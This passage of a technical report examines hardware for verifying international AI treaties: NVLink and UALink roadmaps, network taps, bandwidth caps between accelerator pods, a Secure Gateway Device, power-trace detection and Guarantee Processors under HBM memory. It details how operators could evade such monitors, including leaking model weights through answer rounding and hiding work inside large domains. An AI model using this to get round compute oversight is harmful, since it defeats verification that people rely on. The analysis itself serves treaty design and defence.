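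Nvidia has a working prototype of this arrangement, built from Blackwell GPUs, but Patel and colleagues expect the NVL576 to sell in low volumes, mainly for testing. If so, most Rubin Ultra GPUs would have no optics in their NVLink network.

### The disagreement over Feynman

Nvidia plans to launch its Feynman GPU in 2028. Accounts differ on whether NVLink signals will leave the GPU package as light in the largest Feynman system, the NVL1152, which joins eight Kyber racks.

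Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in his March keynote that Kyber would come in a copper version and a version with co-packaged optics (CPO). The next day he told financial analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO". But Nvidia's technical blog describes optical links "for rack-to-rack scale-up" and doesn't mention optics between a GPU and the switches in its own rack.

To replace the copper between a GPU and a switch, Nvidia would need an optical engine at each end, one of them in or beside the GPU's package. Huang's phrase "all CPO" implies this design if taken literally, but he may only have been contrasting the NVL1152 with racks that have no optics.

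Patel and colleagues think copper will stay inside the rack, though they warn that their forecast "could easily change". They describe this as Nvidia's current plan and cite the manufacturing difficulty, cost and reliability of co-packaged optics. The main argument against their forecast, which they also give, is that Nvidia can't easily double the speed of its electrical lanes again. Faster circuits would need more power and more of the die's edge, and their signals would not travel as far. A short connection to an optical engine in the same package would avoid much of that.

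Two other accounts put the optics with the GPU. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* describes a design with silicon photonics directly on the GPU package. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* reports that Nvidia brought co-packaged optics forward from 2033 to 2028 and that Feynman GPUs will be the first to have them.

Later news hasn't settled the question, though it favours copper. On 13 October, an Nvidia researcher presented a prototype with optical engines on the silicon interposer, next to the compute dies. A package like this would remove the electrical NVLink connection. Nvidia gave no production date, and *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) cites a report that describes the work as preparation for needs beyond 2028. If Nvidia were about to put optics in every Feynman GPU,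 you'd expect the technology to be further along. However, Nvidia could still put the engines on the package substrate, as it already does in its Spectrum-X switches.

Even if "all CPO" is literally true, Nvidia will probably also sell Feynman GPUs with copper links. Huang promised a copper Kyber rack, and Patel and colleagues expect all-copper Feynman systems with 72 and 144 GPUs. A treaty that relied on devices at the copper connectors could require its members to buy those versions.

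The devices themselves would need replacing even if the connectors stayed the same. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) gives a rack's NVLink bandwidth as about 130 TB/s for Blackwell and more than 1,000 TB/s for Feynman. If the Feynman figure is for 144 GPUs, each would have about 7 TB/s, nearly twice Rubin's launch figure of 3.6 TB/s. A device that could just keep up with Rubin would be too slow for Feynman.

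### AMD and the first UALink hardware

AMD's Helios rack, which competes with Nvidia's racks, uses the MI455X accelerator. The first Helios systems send UALink messages over Ethernet, as Shilov (2026) reports in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*. Switches built for UALink alone were supposed to come later, but Marvell, one of the main suppliers, has cancelled them. On 4 December, Shilov reported in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) that Marvell would concentrate on UALink over Ethernet and other Ethernet products.

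This changes which switch a third party would work with. One way to read shared calculations was to put monitoring circuits in a native UALink switch, but there will now be fewer of those switches. Ethernet switches are easier to buy, but a monitor would need to decode each vendor's way of wrapping UALink messages in Ethernet.

Some of the first UALink chips are small and sit partway along a cable or circuit board. In July, Astera Labs announced retimers and redrivers for UALink and Ethernet that run at up to 3.2 Tb/s. A redriver strengthens the signal without recovering the bits. ServerNews' *Astera Labs представила первые в отрасли 3,2-Тбит/с интеллектуальные ретаймеры и редрайверы* (2026) notes that the chips follow a standard footprint from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. A security chip with the same footprint could in principle replace a retimer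 without a new circuit board, but fitting enough memory and processing into that space would be difficult.

AMD plans to launch the MI500 in 2027. Marvell's decision makes the MI500 more likely to use Ethernet than native UALink, but Ethernet can run over copper or fibre, so this doesn't indicate where the optics will be.

### Custom accelerators with optics in the package

A cloud company that designs its own accelerator could put optics in the package before Nvidia does. The Ayar Labs and Alchip design described earlier is meant for such customers. In June 2026, Ayar Labs and Lightmatter joined NVLink Fusion, so a company could combine Nvidia's protocol with another supplier's in-package optics. The accelerator's NVLink traffic would then leave the package only as light, even if Nvidia kept copper for its own GPUs.

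Marvell, which helps cloud companies develop custom chips, is also working on optics. *AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers* (Albertson, 2026) reports that the company is pairing photonic memory with an optical SerDes made on a 2 nm process. These efforts make it plausible that custom accelerators will be the first to switch from electrical to optical scale-up links, but a supplier's announcement is weaker evidence than an accelerator with a launch date.

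| Product | Date | Location of the optics | Electrical scale-up link outside the accelerator package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | second half of 2026 | scale-out network only | yes |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | expected third quarter of 2026 | pluggable modules between racks, if needed | yes |
| AMD Helios (MI455X) | first systems shown June 2026 | outside the accelerator package | yes |
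| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL72 and NVL144 | 2027 | scale-out network only | yes |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2027, low volume expected | NVLink switches, between racks | yes |
| AMD MI500 | 2027 | unclear | unclear |
| Nvidia Feynman NVL72 and NVL144 | 2028 | scale-out network only, on the SemiAnalysis forecast | yes, on the same forecast |
| Nvidia Feynman NVL1152 | 2028 | between racks; disputed inside the rack | disputed |
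| Ayar Labs and Alchip design | no launch date | accelerator package | no |
| Nvidia optics on the interposer | research prototype | accelerator package | no |

### How long an integrated processor would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long it would take for accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware to replace those without it. They expect manufacturers to need one to four years to change all the leading designs. They also use an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which suggests that an older generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Adding the two periods gives 3.7 to 7.9 years.

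If manufacturers started active work in December 2026, the process would finish between August 2030 and November 2034. Each year of negotiation before that work starts would delay both dates by a year.

The length of the design stage is less certain. Petrie and Aarne call their range rough and note that Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. Some sources told them that a major change takes Nvidia about three years. A change begun in December 2026 would then be ready at the end of 2029, too late for Feynman's launch. Nvidia introduces a new architecture about every two years and updates its GPUs in the years between, so the change would have to go into a later update or Feynman's successor. A one-year change could be ready for Feynman, but only if Nvidia could still alter the design.

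The estimate for replacing old chips depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Old accelerators lose importance mainly because new ones outnumber and outperform them. If total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and owners keep all their old chips, the old chips' share after *t* years is

share = *g*^(−*t*)

If the total doubles each year, the old chips' share falls to 15% after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9 years. If growth slowed to 50% a year, reaching those shares would take 4.6 and 6.7 years. With the same one to four years of design work added, the whole process would take 5.6 to 10.7 years and finish between mid-2032 and the second half of 2037. Petrie and Aarne expect that growth could slow after 2030, when AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

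Epoch AI's range also covers only frontier development. A 7% share might be too small to compete with the newest clusters but still large enough for a project that a treaty is meant to prevent. Old chips may stay in use longer in countries that can't buy the latest ones. The parties to an agreement covering those chips would need to register, retrofit or retire them instead of waiting for them to become obsolete.

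### Retrofitting the racks already in use

Technicians can add a retrofit device to accelerators already in use, which avoids waiting for older chips to fall out of use. A third party would still need time to design, manufacture and test the device. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a retrofitted device may be easier to disconnect from the accelerator, and that someone could tamper with it between the factory and the data centre. Firmware updates would be faster still, but they rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

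In Rubin's racks, the network cards sit in modular bays at the front of each compute tray, where technicians could swap them for flexHEG versions. Operators can also replace an NVLink switch tray while the rack keeps running, and could install modified switches this way. Nvidia contributed its Blackwell rack design to the Open Compute Project, which gives outsiders a starting point for the mechanical parts, but not for NVLink's signals.

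Nvidia removed the cables inside the compute trays to speed up assembly, so adding a device inside a tray would probably require a new circuit board. A device at the back of the rack, between the trays and the copper spine, would have to fit a space that Nvidia designed only for connectors.

Even if Nvidia launched every Feynman GPU in mid-2028 with optics in its package, the copper-linked generation before it would still matter for frontier development until sometime between early 2031 and mid-2032, based on Epoch AI's figures. Devices that attach to copper links could cover those older accelerators, but not the new ones.

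New accelerators would be a problem if the integrated Guarantee Processor took the full four years to design. It would then first appear in December 2030, and accelerators sold in the two and a half years before that would have neither a copper NVLink connection nor a built-in processor. Inspectors would have to rely on the fibre, the switches and any other links those accelerators still had. If the design took only one year, the processor would be ready before Feynman and there would be no gap.

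## What can still be monitored or blocked from outside the package

Until accelerators have a built-in Guarantee Processor, a security processor has to work from outside the package. It could sit at the scale-up switch, the network card, the edge of a rack or the gateway between a data centre and the outside world. A device placed further out is easier to install and can cover more accelerators, but it can observe less of what they do.

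| Location | What a device can observe | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up switch | data passing between accelerators on one scale-up network | exchanges between accelerators | work inside each package; instructions from the CPU |
| Network card | data passing between scale-up networks; on some cards, storage and internet traffic | anything that enters or leaves through the card | exchanges over the scale-up network |
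| Edge of the rack | the rack's combined external traffic | joint work by several racks | everything inside the rack |
| Data centre gateway | requests, answers and files that enter or leave | the export of results | all the computing inside |

In all four places, the device can measure encrypted traffic and cut it off, but it needs keys to read the contents.

### Chip-level and server-level taps

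*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of network taps. Chip-level taps go on an accelerator's links to its memory or to other accelerators, including NVLink and its switches. These links carry terabytes per second, Nvidia keeps NVLink's design private, and the memory shares a package with the compute die. Server-level taps go on network cards, InfiniBand links and ordinary network switches. They handle about 100 GB/s, the specifications are more open, and technicians can replace the parts.

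Baker and colleagues expect server-level taps to be easier to build but less informative. They suggest these taps may work better as a supplement to re-running samples of the declared work than as a guarantee on their own.

Neither kind could store everything, so both would have to keep a random sample. In the procedure Baker and colleagues outline, the sample includes kernels, the small programs that an accelerator runs. The inspectors re-run some of them on hardware they trust, to confirm that each does what it appears to do. They then have to show that the cluster ran only the code its operator declared. They could predict the traffic from the declared code, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this problem unsolved, and it affects every tap inside the data centre, however good its access.

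### The scale-up switch

A scale-up switch already receives every message it forwards as ordinary digital data. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, research note, last updated April 2026) suggests changing the switch chip to copy a sample of this data to a monitoring port. The extra circuits would be small and wouldn't delay the live traffic, but only the switch's manufacturer could add them.

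The alternative is a retimer on the copper link that also outputs a copy of the data. This would need help from the retimer's manufacturer instead, and each retimer would add at least 60 nanoseconds of latency. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

Sampling would make the volume of traffic manageable. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's 144-GPU Kyber rack will have 72 switch chips, each forwarding 3.6 TB/s. A monitor on one chip that kept one message in 36,000 would record 100 MB/s, which a single hard drive can handle. If a hidden job produced 1% of the messages, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. To recognise it, inspectors would have to try to reproduce the sampled messages, because data from an undeclared model looks much like data from a declared one.

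In the planned 576-GPU system, the optical links between racks would be easier to tap, but a tap there would miss all traffic between GPUs in the same rack.

### Google's TPUs have no central switch

Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional grid. Each TPU has direct links to six neighbours, and a message to a distant TPU passes through the ones in between. There is no central switch where a monitor could capture all the traffic.

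The grid consists of cubes of 64 TPUs. Copper links join the TPUs within a cube, and fibres join the cubes. The fibres pass through optical switches that steer the light with mirrors and can't read it. A full pod of seventh-generation TPUs has 9,216 chips, or 144 cubes, and the links add up as follows:

9,216 chips × 6 links ÷ 2 = 27,648 links in the pod

144 cubes × 144 links = 20,736 links inside cubes

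27,648 − 20,736 = 6,912 links between cubes

Splitters could copy the traffic on the 6,912 fibre links if those links can tolerate the loss of light. The other three-quarters of the links are copper, and each would need its own active device. By comparison, monitors in 18 switch chips would cover all the NVLink traffic in a 72-GPU Nvidia rack.

Blocking a single chip is also harder in a grid than with a switch, which can stop forwarding one GPU's messages without affecting the rest. Petrie and Aarne note that one failed device in Google's layout complicates routing for the others, and deliberately blocking a TPU would presumably do the same.

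### Larger scale-up networks leave less for network cards

Engineers call the group of accelerators on one scale-up network a domain. Suppose that a job runs on *G* accelerators in domains of *D* accelerators each, and that every accelerator sends the same amount of data to every other. Each one has *G* − 1 partners, of which *G* − *D* are in other domains, so the share of traffic that has to leave a domain is

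share = (*G* − *D*) ÷ (*G* − 1)

For a job on 1,152 accelerators, this gives:

| Accelerators per domain | Example | Share that leaves the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | H100 server | 99% |
| 72 | Nvidia's current racks | 94% |
| 144 | Kyber rack, due in 2027 | 88% |
| 576 | eight joined racks, due in 2027 | 50% |
| 1,152 | eight joined Kyber racks, due in 2028 | 0% |

The size of the domain matters only relative to the size of the job. A job running on 100,000 accelerators would still send 99% of its traffic outside a domain of 1,152 accelerators.

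Network cards usually carry a much smaller share of the traffic than the formula predicts, because developers put the accelerators that communicate most in the same domain, where the links are fastest. Accelerators that divide up the arithmetic of each layer in a model have to exchange results many times per step, so developers try to keep them together. Groups that train separate copies of the model on different data need to exchange only gradients, the adjustments each copy has calculated, and can do so once per step, so developers let this traffic cross between domains. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to the even exchange that the formula assumes, because each token may need an expert in any part of the cluster.

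The small share can still be very informative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses Meta's training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as an example. Each group of 128 H100s had to send about 131 GB/s of gradients, or about 1 GB/s per GPU, while an H100's NVLink can carry 450 GB/s each way. But a cluster that repeatedly exchanges blocks of data as large as the whole model is probably training it, and interlocks on the network cards could record that pattern.

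A training job that fits inside one domain is a bigger problem, because the network cards would carry the training data in and the finished model out, but none of the gradients. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs in 56 days. A domain of 1,152 GPUs could do the same work in the same time if each GPU were 1.8 times as fast as an H800, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are already faster than that.

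A network card could make up for some of this by reading the accelerator's memory directly, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. When they wrote in 2025, however, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked outside devices from doing so. Baker and colleagues propose another check: a tap sends the cluster enough data to fill most of its memory, then requests it back. If the cluster can return all of it, there was little room for a hidden model at that moment.

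Some data centres have a separate network for storage, and Cankaya ranks taps on this network as the second priority, after the gateway. These taps would show which datasets and models the accelerators load, and when they save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model. Cankaya estimates the cost of the taps at 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost.

Checkpoints could expose a training run that never leaves its domain if they are saved over the storage network. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 1,152 GPUs would stop every day or two and lose all progress since its last checkpoint. But the operator could avoid the storage network by saving checkpoints on drives inside the compute trays. Petrie and Aarne count eight drive slots in each tray of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, so inspectors would have to check that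 the slots were empty or monitor the drives.

### The FPGAs in Nvidia's Groq trays

In Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack, the FPGAs already sit where an external security processor would go, between the LPUs and both the host CPU and the Ethernet network. Patel and colleagues describe the tray they expected Nvidia to ship, with 16 LPUs and two FPGAs. Each LPU has 95 lanes of 100 Gb/s:

| Lanes per LPU | Other end | Path |
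|---|---|---|
| 60 | the 15 other LPUs in the tray, four lanes each | circuit board |
| 30 | one LPU in each of the 15 other trays, two lanes each | copper backplane |
| 4 | LPUs in other racks | cages on the front panel |
| 1 | FPGA | circuit board |

The FPGA is on one of each LPU's 95 lanes, so about 1% of an LPU's bandwidth passes through it. Its eight LPUs together can send it 100 GB/s, the same rate at which Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card can encrypt data, so keeping up with that traffic should be feasible.

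That 1% could be very useful, depending on how the operator divides the work. In one arrangement Nvidia intends, GPUs and LPUs split each layer of a model. The GPUs handle attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, and the LPUs handle the feed-forward networks, which hold most of the parameters. All the data they send back and forth at each layer crosses the FPGAs.

An FPGA could therefore log what went into a feed-forward network and what came out. An inspector with access to the model's parameters could recompute a sample of the results. The data on the direct links between LPUs would matter less, because it would be intermediate steps between an input and an output that the FPGAs had already recorded.

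The operator could instead use the LPUs alone to generate text. The data passing from layer to layer would then stay on the direct links. The FPGAs would carry the prompts and answers. They might also carry the model's stored record of the conversation, because each FPGA has up to 256 GB of memory to hold it.

The FPGA is also a good place to block traffic. An LPU has no other route to the CPU or the GPUs, so the FPGA could stop instructions and new data from reaching it. The LPUs could still communicate with one another, including across racks through the front-panel cages, where a third party could add its own device.

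To use these FPGAs for security, Nvidia would have to make them accept only approved configurations, because anyone able to reprogram one could remove the monitoring. The opportunity also may not last, because Patel and colleagues expect a later LPU to use NVLink instead of Groq's own links, which could make the FPGAs' translation unnecessary.

### Limiting bandwidth at the edge of the rack

A device at the edge of a rack can prevent some kinds of work without reading any data. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of about 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each pod and links between pods that are too slow for training. The networking equipment would have a physical switch with two settings, such as 400 Gb/s and 1 Mb/s. Inspectors would confirm the setting through visits and security cameras, without needing to see the operator's models, data or code.

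The proposal works because answering questions requires far less communication than training. Scher and Thiergart compare the two for Llama 3.1:

- **Training:** Each pod has to send 405 billion gradients of two bytes each, or 810 GB, every 6.2 seconds. This comes to about 131 GB/s.
- **Answering questions:** A pod can take in about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this comes to 85 KB/s.

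The first figure is about 1.5 million times the second. The gap narrows if developers adapt their training to slow links. Experiments suggest that pods could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Training would then need only 13.1 MB/s. A limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) would still make each exchange take about a hundred times longer than it would at that rate.

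A pod could also hold only some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next pod. For Llama, it would then have to send about 33 KB per token, so the limit would allow about four tokens per second. During Meta's training, each group of 128 GPUs processed about 21,000 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise the rate to about 380 tokens per second, which is still far too slow.

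However, at 125 KB/s it would also take 75 days to load the model into a pod. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing periods of full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. The pods could also exchange gradients then, but with 6.2-second steps, these exchanges would be about 28,000 steps apart. In the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite, the longest reported gap was 500 steps, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. Better methods could weaken the limit further. Scher and Thiergart present their numbers only as an illustration.

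Faster text generation has already made the proposed limit too tight. Using speeds that DeepSeek reported, Cankaya calculates that 256 GPUs of the H100's generation can generate 385,000 tokens per second. A pod of 128 would generate half as many, and the tokens alone would need about 410 KB/s, more than three times the limit. Many services also wrap each token in about 250 bytes of formatting, which would bring the total to 48 MB/s. A limit that high would leave enough bandwidth for compressed training, so the operator would have to add the formatting outside the pod.

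Larger domains are a more fundamental difficulty, because the limit does not stop training within a pod. A pod of 128 H100s would need 19 years to do the work that Meta's 16,384 GPUs did in 54 days. A domain of 1,152 GPUs, each ten times as fast, would need 77 days. A treaty would therefore have to cap a pod's total computing power rather than its number of chips. Operators would have to divide the largest Nvidia systems into smaller domains. An inspector could verify this more easily if they left out the fibres between racks than if they partitioned the system in Nvidia's software.

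### The Secure Gateway Device

A monitor at the data centre's gateway has to handle much less data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a Secure Gateway Device for this position, intended to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

A request to an AI model would pass through the device as follows:

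1. The request arrives encrypted, and the data centre's front-end gateway decrypts it.
2. The device, which sits just behind this gateway, overwrites parts of the message header that could carry a hidden signal, such as port numbers. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a signal either.
3. The device calculates a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and doesn't reveal the data.
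4. The device forwards the request to the accelerators and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data.

The answer returns by the same route. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must supply the data matching each one to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that it gives the same answer.

If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the probability that *k* random checks find at least one is

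probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified 0.1% of the records. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much data the centre handles, but in a larger data centre, 0.1% is more hidden work.

The two sides don't need to trust the same processor. To overwrite the headers, the device needs random values that neither side can choose. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. An optical splitter on the fibre to the inspectors gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device isn't sending anything else.

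Hashing very short messages would be risky for the operator, because an inspector could hash every token in a model's vocabulary, about 200,000, and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over several messages.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out about 40 GB/s if it did nothing but stream text at full speed. This is less than 3% of what a single Rubin GPU can send over NVLink. A year of this traffic would come to 1,260 petabytes, and storing it would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives at early 2026 prices. They put this at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They have only simulated part of the design in software, at about 39 Mb/s, but FPGA taps that stock exchanges already use run at up to 400 Gb/s.

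The largest leak identified is in the model's answers. Rounding differences can make the same model give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so the inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token within that tolerance. With 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens per second, this would be 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

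This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of the leak. Cankaya's research note gives a rough figure of 100 bits per second for a tightly controlled gateway. At that rate, leaking the same model would take about 2,500 years.

### Work that never leaves the building

The Secure Gateway Device can't detect computing whose results stay inside the data centre. An operator could train and use a forbidden model on site, or send out only a short answer, such as a single bit reporting whether an experiment succeeded. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say that inspectors would need separate checks on how accelerator time is used.

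They also argue that enough successful checks would show that the cluster had no spare capacity for hidden work. This is convincing only if the declared work keeps the cluster busy. If the declared work used 90% of the GPUs in a 100,000-GPU data centre, the other 10,000 could run a hidden job on almost five times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used to train V3.

The paper includes plans for further work on taps inside the data centre, and Cankaya's research note already outlines the options. Optical taps on the links between groups of a few hundred accelerators would add about 0.2% to the data centre's total cost, and taps closer to the accelerators would add up to 1.5%. The taps would record random samples of the traffic.

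Splitters would be practical only on single-mode fibre, which is standard for longer links. Many shorter links use multimode fibre, for which no suitable amplifier exists to make up for the light that the splitter diverts. The operator would have to replace the transceivers on those links before installing splitters. Cankaya also warns that larger copper domains will put more traffic beyond the reach of optical taps, and so expects inspectors to rely more on the gateway and the storage network.

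Inspectors could also measure the building's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test for whether an operator that declared question-answering is running training instead. During training, thousands of accelerators tend to compute and wait in unison, so their power use rises and falls together. The test checks for this rhythm at 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. A meter that averaged its readings over a full second would be too slow, because averaging over more than about 0.6 seconds cancels some of those frequencies.

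The operator controls the equipment between the accelerators and the meter, and batteries or power supplies there can smooth the power readings. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these readings could reliably classify a state's workloads if it was trying to hide them. Power readings are better suited to flagging a data centre for closer inspection than to proving a violation.

### Choosing the size of the enclosure

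A device outside the package also needs a secure enclosure, which could surround a tray, a rack or the whole building. The enclosure's size determines which links need protection.

An enclosure around a compute tray would cover the GPUs, the CPU and the links between them. NVLink would still exit through the tray's rear connectors, so those connections would need encryption or an interlock. An enclosure around the whole rack would also cover NVLink, leaving only the network, storage, management and power cables to check. But a device outside the rack couldn't observe the NVLink traffic, so monitoring it would require modified switches inside the enclosure.

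Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. A rack enclosure could follow Nvidia's published standard dimensions. It would also have to let heat out, and a single Blackwell GPU can produce 1,200 watts. Air vents could give an attacker a way in, so Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path. In a liquid-cooled rack, the coolant could stay in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

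Maintenance gets harder as the enclosure grows. From Meta's Llama 3 training, Cankaya and colleagues derive a rate of one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. Dividing this by the number of GPUs gives the average time between failures:

| Enclosure | GPUs | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tray | 4 | 17 months |
| Rack | 72 | 29 days |
| Eight joined Kyber racks | 1,152 | 43 hours |
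| Building | 100,000 | 30 minutes |

A 72-GPU rack would have about 50 failures in four years, though many failures need only a restart. If one in ten required a new GPU, the operator would have to open the enclosure five times or start with five spares. Spares work better in Nvidia's design, where any GPU can reach any other through the switches, than in Google's grid.

Anyone who opens the enclosure could tamper with the hardware inside, so inspectors would probably want to be present each time. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to search for a weakness, and breaking into one rack would expose 72 GPUs, compared with four in a tray.

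A building-scale enclosure consists of walls, cameras, seals and guards. Most data centres already have cameras, so this is the quickest option to set up, and the Secure Gateway Device relies on it. The device is useless if data can leave another way, such as through a hidden radio transmitter or on a drive in a technician's pocket. These measures also can't disable the accelerators when someone breaks the rules, so a government that openly left a treaty could send the inspectors home and keep using every chip.

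## Ways to put a Guarantee Processor inside the package

A Guarantee Processor sealed inside the package could disable an accelerator, which walls and cameras cannot do. It would also be closer to the computation than any device on a cable. It could sit under the memory, in the chiplet that carries traffic out of the package, or on the compute die, but each of these options requires new silicon. It could also be new firmware for processors already on the die.

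| Position | What it can observe | What it can block | Data rate at that point on a Rubin GPU | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under each HBM stack | reads and writes to that stack | memory access, more easily if the memory controller is in the stack | 2.4 TB/s per stack | memory maker and accelerator designer |
| Chiplet for external traffic | data entering and leaving on its links | individual messages | 3 TB/s for NVLink | chiplet supplier and package designer |
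| Block on the compute die | potentially all memory requests and external traffic | individual requests | 19.2 TB/s for memory, plus the external links | accelerator designer |
| Firmware on existing processors | commands, counters and samples of memory | the whole accelerator | only what it samples | whoever holds the signing key |

Rubin has eight HBM stacks, so each one supplies an eighth of the 19.2 TB/s.

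### Logic under the memory

An HBM stack has a logic die at the bottom, called the base die, which connects the memory dies above it to the rest of the package. In the HBM3E generation, more than 1,000 wires run from each stack to the compute die (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). Everything the compute die reads from or writes to memory passes through a base die. Siemens (2026) puts the bandwidth at over 1.2 TB/s per stack for HBM3E and 2 TB/s for its successor, HBM4.

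*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks. The chiplet would monitor memory traffic and sign statements about the work the accelerator had done, without requiring trust in the compute die. The statements could be based on memory snapshots, the instructions the GPU fetched, or checks of randomly chosen calculations and data transfers.

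Petrie and Aarne describe how auditors could use memory snapshots. At random times, the Guarantee Processor stores a hash of the memory's contents. The developer later supplies full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the memory got from one state to the next. The developer would therefore have to account for any hidden model that was in memory at one of those moments.

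The snapshot has to capture the whole memory at a single instant. Reading all 80 GB of an H100's HBM at 3 TB/s would take about 27 milliseconds. If the accelerator kept working during that time, the snapshot could mix new values from one part of memory with old values from another, and no correct rerun would reproduce it.

*Secure, Consistent, and High-Performance Memory Snapshotting* (Cox, Yan and colleagues, 2018) solves a similar problem for ordinary computers. When a program tries to change a page of memory that the snapshot hasn't reached, the memory controller saves the old contents first, without pausing the program. Logic next to memory inside the processor's package signs each page, and untrusted software carries the pages to storage. The software can lose pages but can't alter them without detection. Cox and colleagues estimate that the hardware would add less than 1% to the chip's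 area.

The same method could work under HBM, but the chiplet would need spare memory for the old contents, and the chiplets under all the stacks would have to start the snapshot at the same instant. Exporting the snapshot would also be slow. An H100's PCIe link would take 1.25 seconds to export 80 GB at 64 GB/s, so the developer might prefer to save only occasional snapshots and recreate the others by rerunning the work.

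Checking a calculation takes much less data. If the accelerator multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the chiplet can recompute one entry of the result from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. At two bytes per number, it reads 32 KB and does about 16,000 operations, compared with about 1.1 trillion for the whole multiplication.

The chiplet also needs a description of the calculation the accelerator was supposed to do. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could declare the whole job in advance, or that the CPU or accelerator could declare each operation as it happens. A mixture-of-experts model would need the second method, because the data determine which experts run. The declarations have to arrive before the accelerator overwrites the inputs, or the chiplet will have nothing to check against.

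An accelerator can produce correct results while also doing undeclared work. A processor in the memory position is better placed to detect this than one that only rechecks results, because hidden work normally needs memory too. The reads and writes for that work would appear in the traffic without a matching declaration.

Some work would still bypass the chiplet. A compute die keeps recently used data in its own caches, and instructions also stay in a cache after the GPU first fetches them. Developers often combine several operations so that the intermediate results never reach HBM, and the chiplet would then have to recompute the combined operation from its inputs. Nvidia's Groq LPUs keep their working data in memory on the die and have no HBM, so this design couldn't cover them at all.

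An operator could also try to hide data from the chiplet by encrypting it. Petrie and Aarne note that software on a GPU could encrypt data before writing it to HBM, and a determined operator could accept losing the roughly 11% of an H100's computing power that this would take. But the encrypted data wouldn't match any declared calculation, so the attempt would be visible if the rules required complete declarations.

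Splitting the memory into stacks makes checking harder. GPUs spread data across the stacks to use their combined bandwidth, so one matrix row may be in pieces under several chiplets. The stacks have no direct links to one another. To assemble the row, the chiplets would have to send the pieces through the compute die and sign them so that the die couldn't alter them.

Heat is a further constraint. A Guarantee Processor of the size Petrie and Aarne want would use about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's 1,200 watts, or about 6 watts. That is 0.8 watts under each of the GPU's eight memory stacks. This seems manageable, but memory tolerates heat badly, and Patel and colleagues report that HBM is already the most common cause of GPU failures.

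Petrie also expects the chiplet's position under the memory to protect it from tampering. That is plausible, though Patel and colleagues describe a supply network that lets buyers in China desolder HBM stacks from GPU packages and reuse them, so stacks can survive removal from at least some packages. Getting rid of the chiplets would be harder than salvaging stacks, because an owner would have to replace every stack on a working accelerator and do this for thousands of accelerators.

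### Custom base dies and NVHBM

Petrie's chiplet could be an extra die under a standard stack or part of the base die itself. An extra die would need one more bond, and each bond can fail. At Patel and colleagues' illustrative success rate of 99% per bond, the added bond would ruin about 1% of otherwise working stacks. The extra die would also take up some of the stack's height, which is currently limited to 775 micrometres, the thickness of the compute die beside it. Memory makers want all of that height for more memory.

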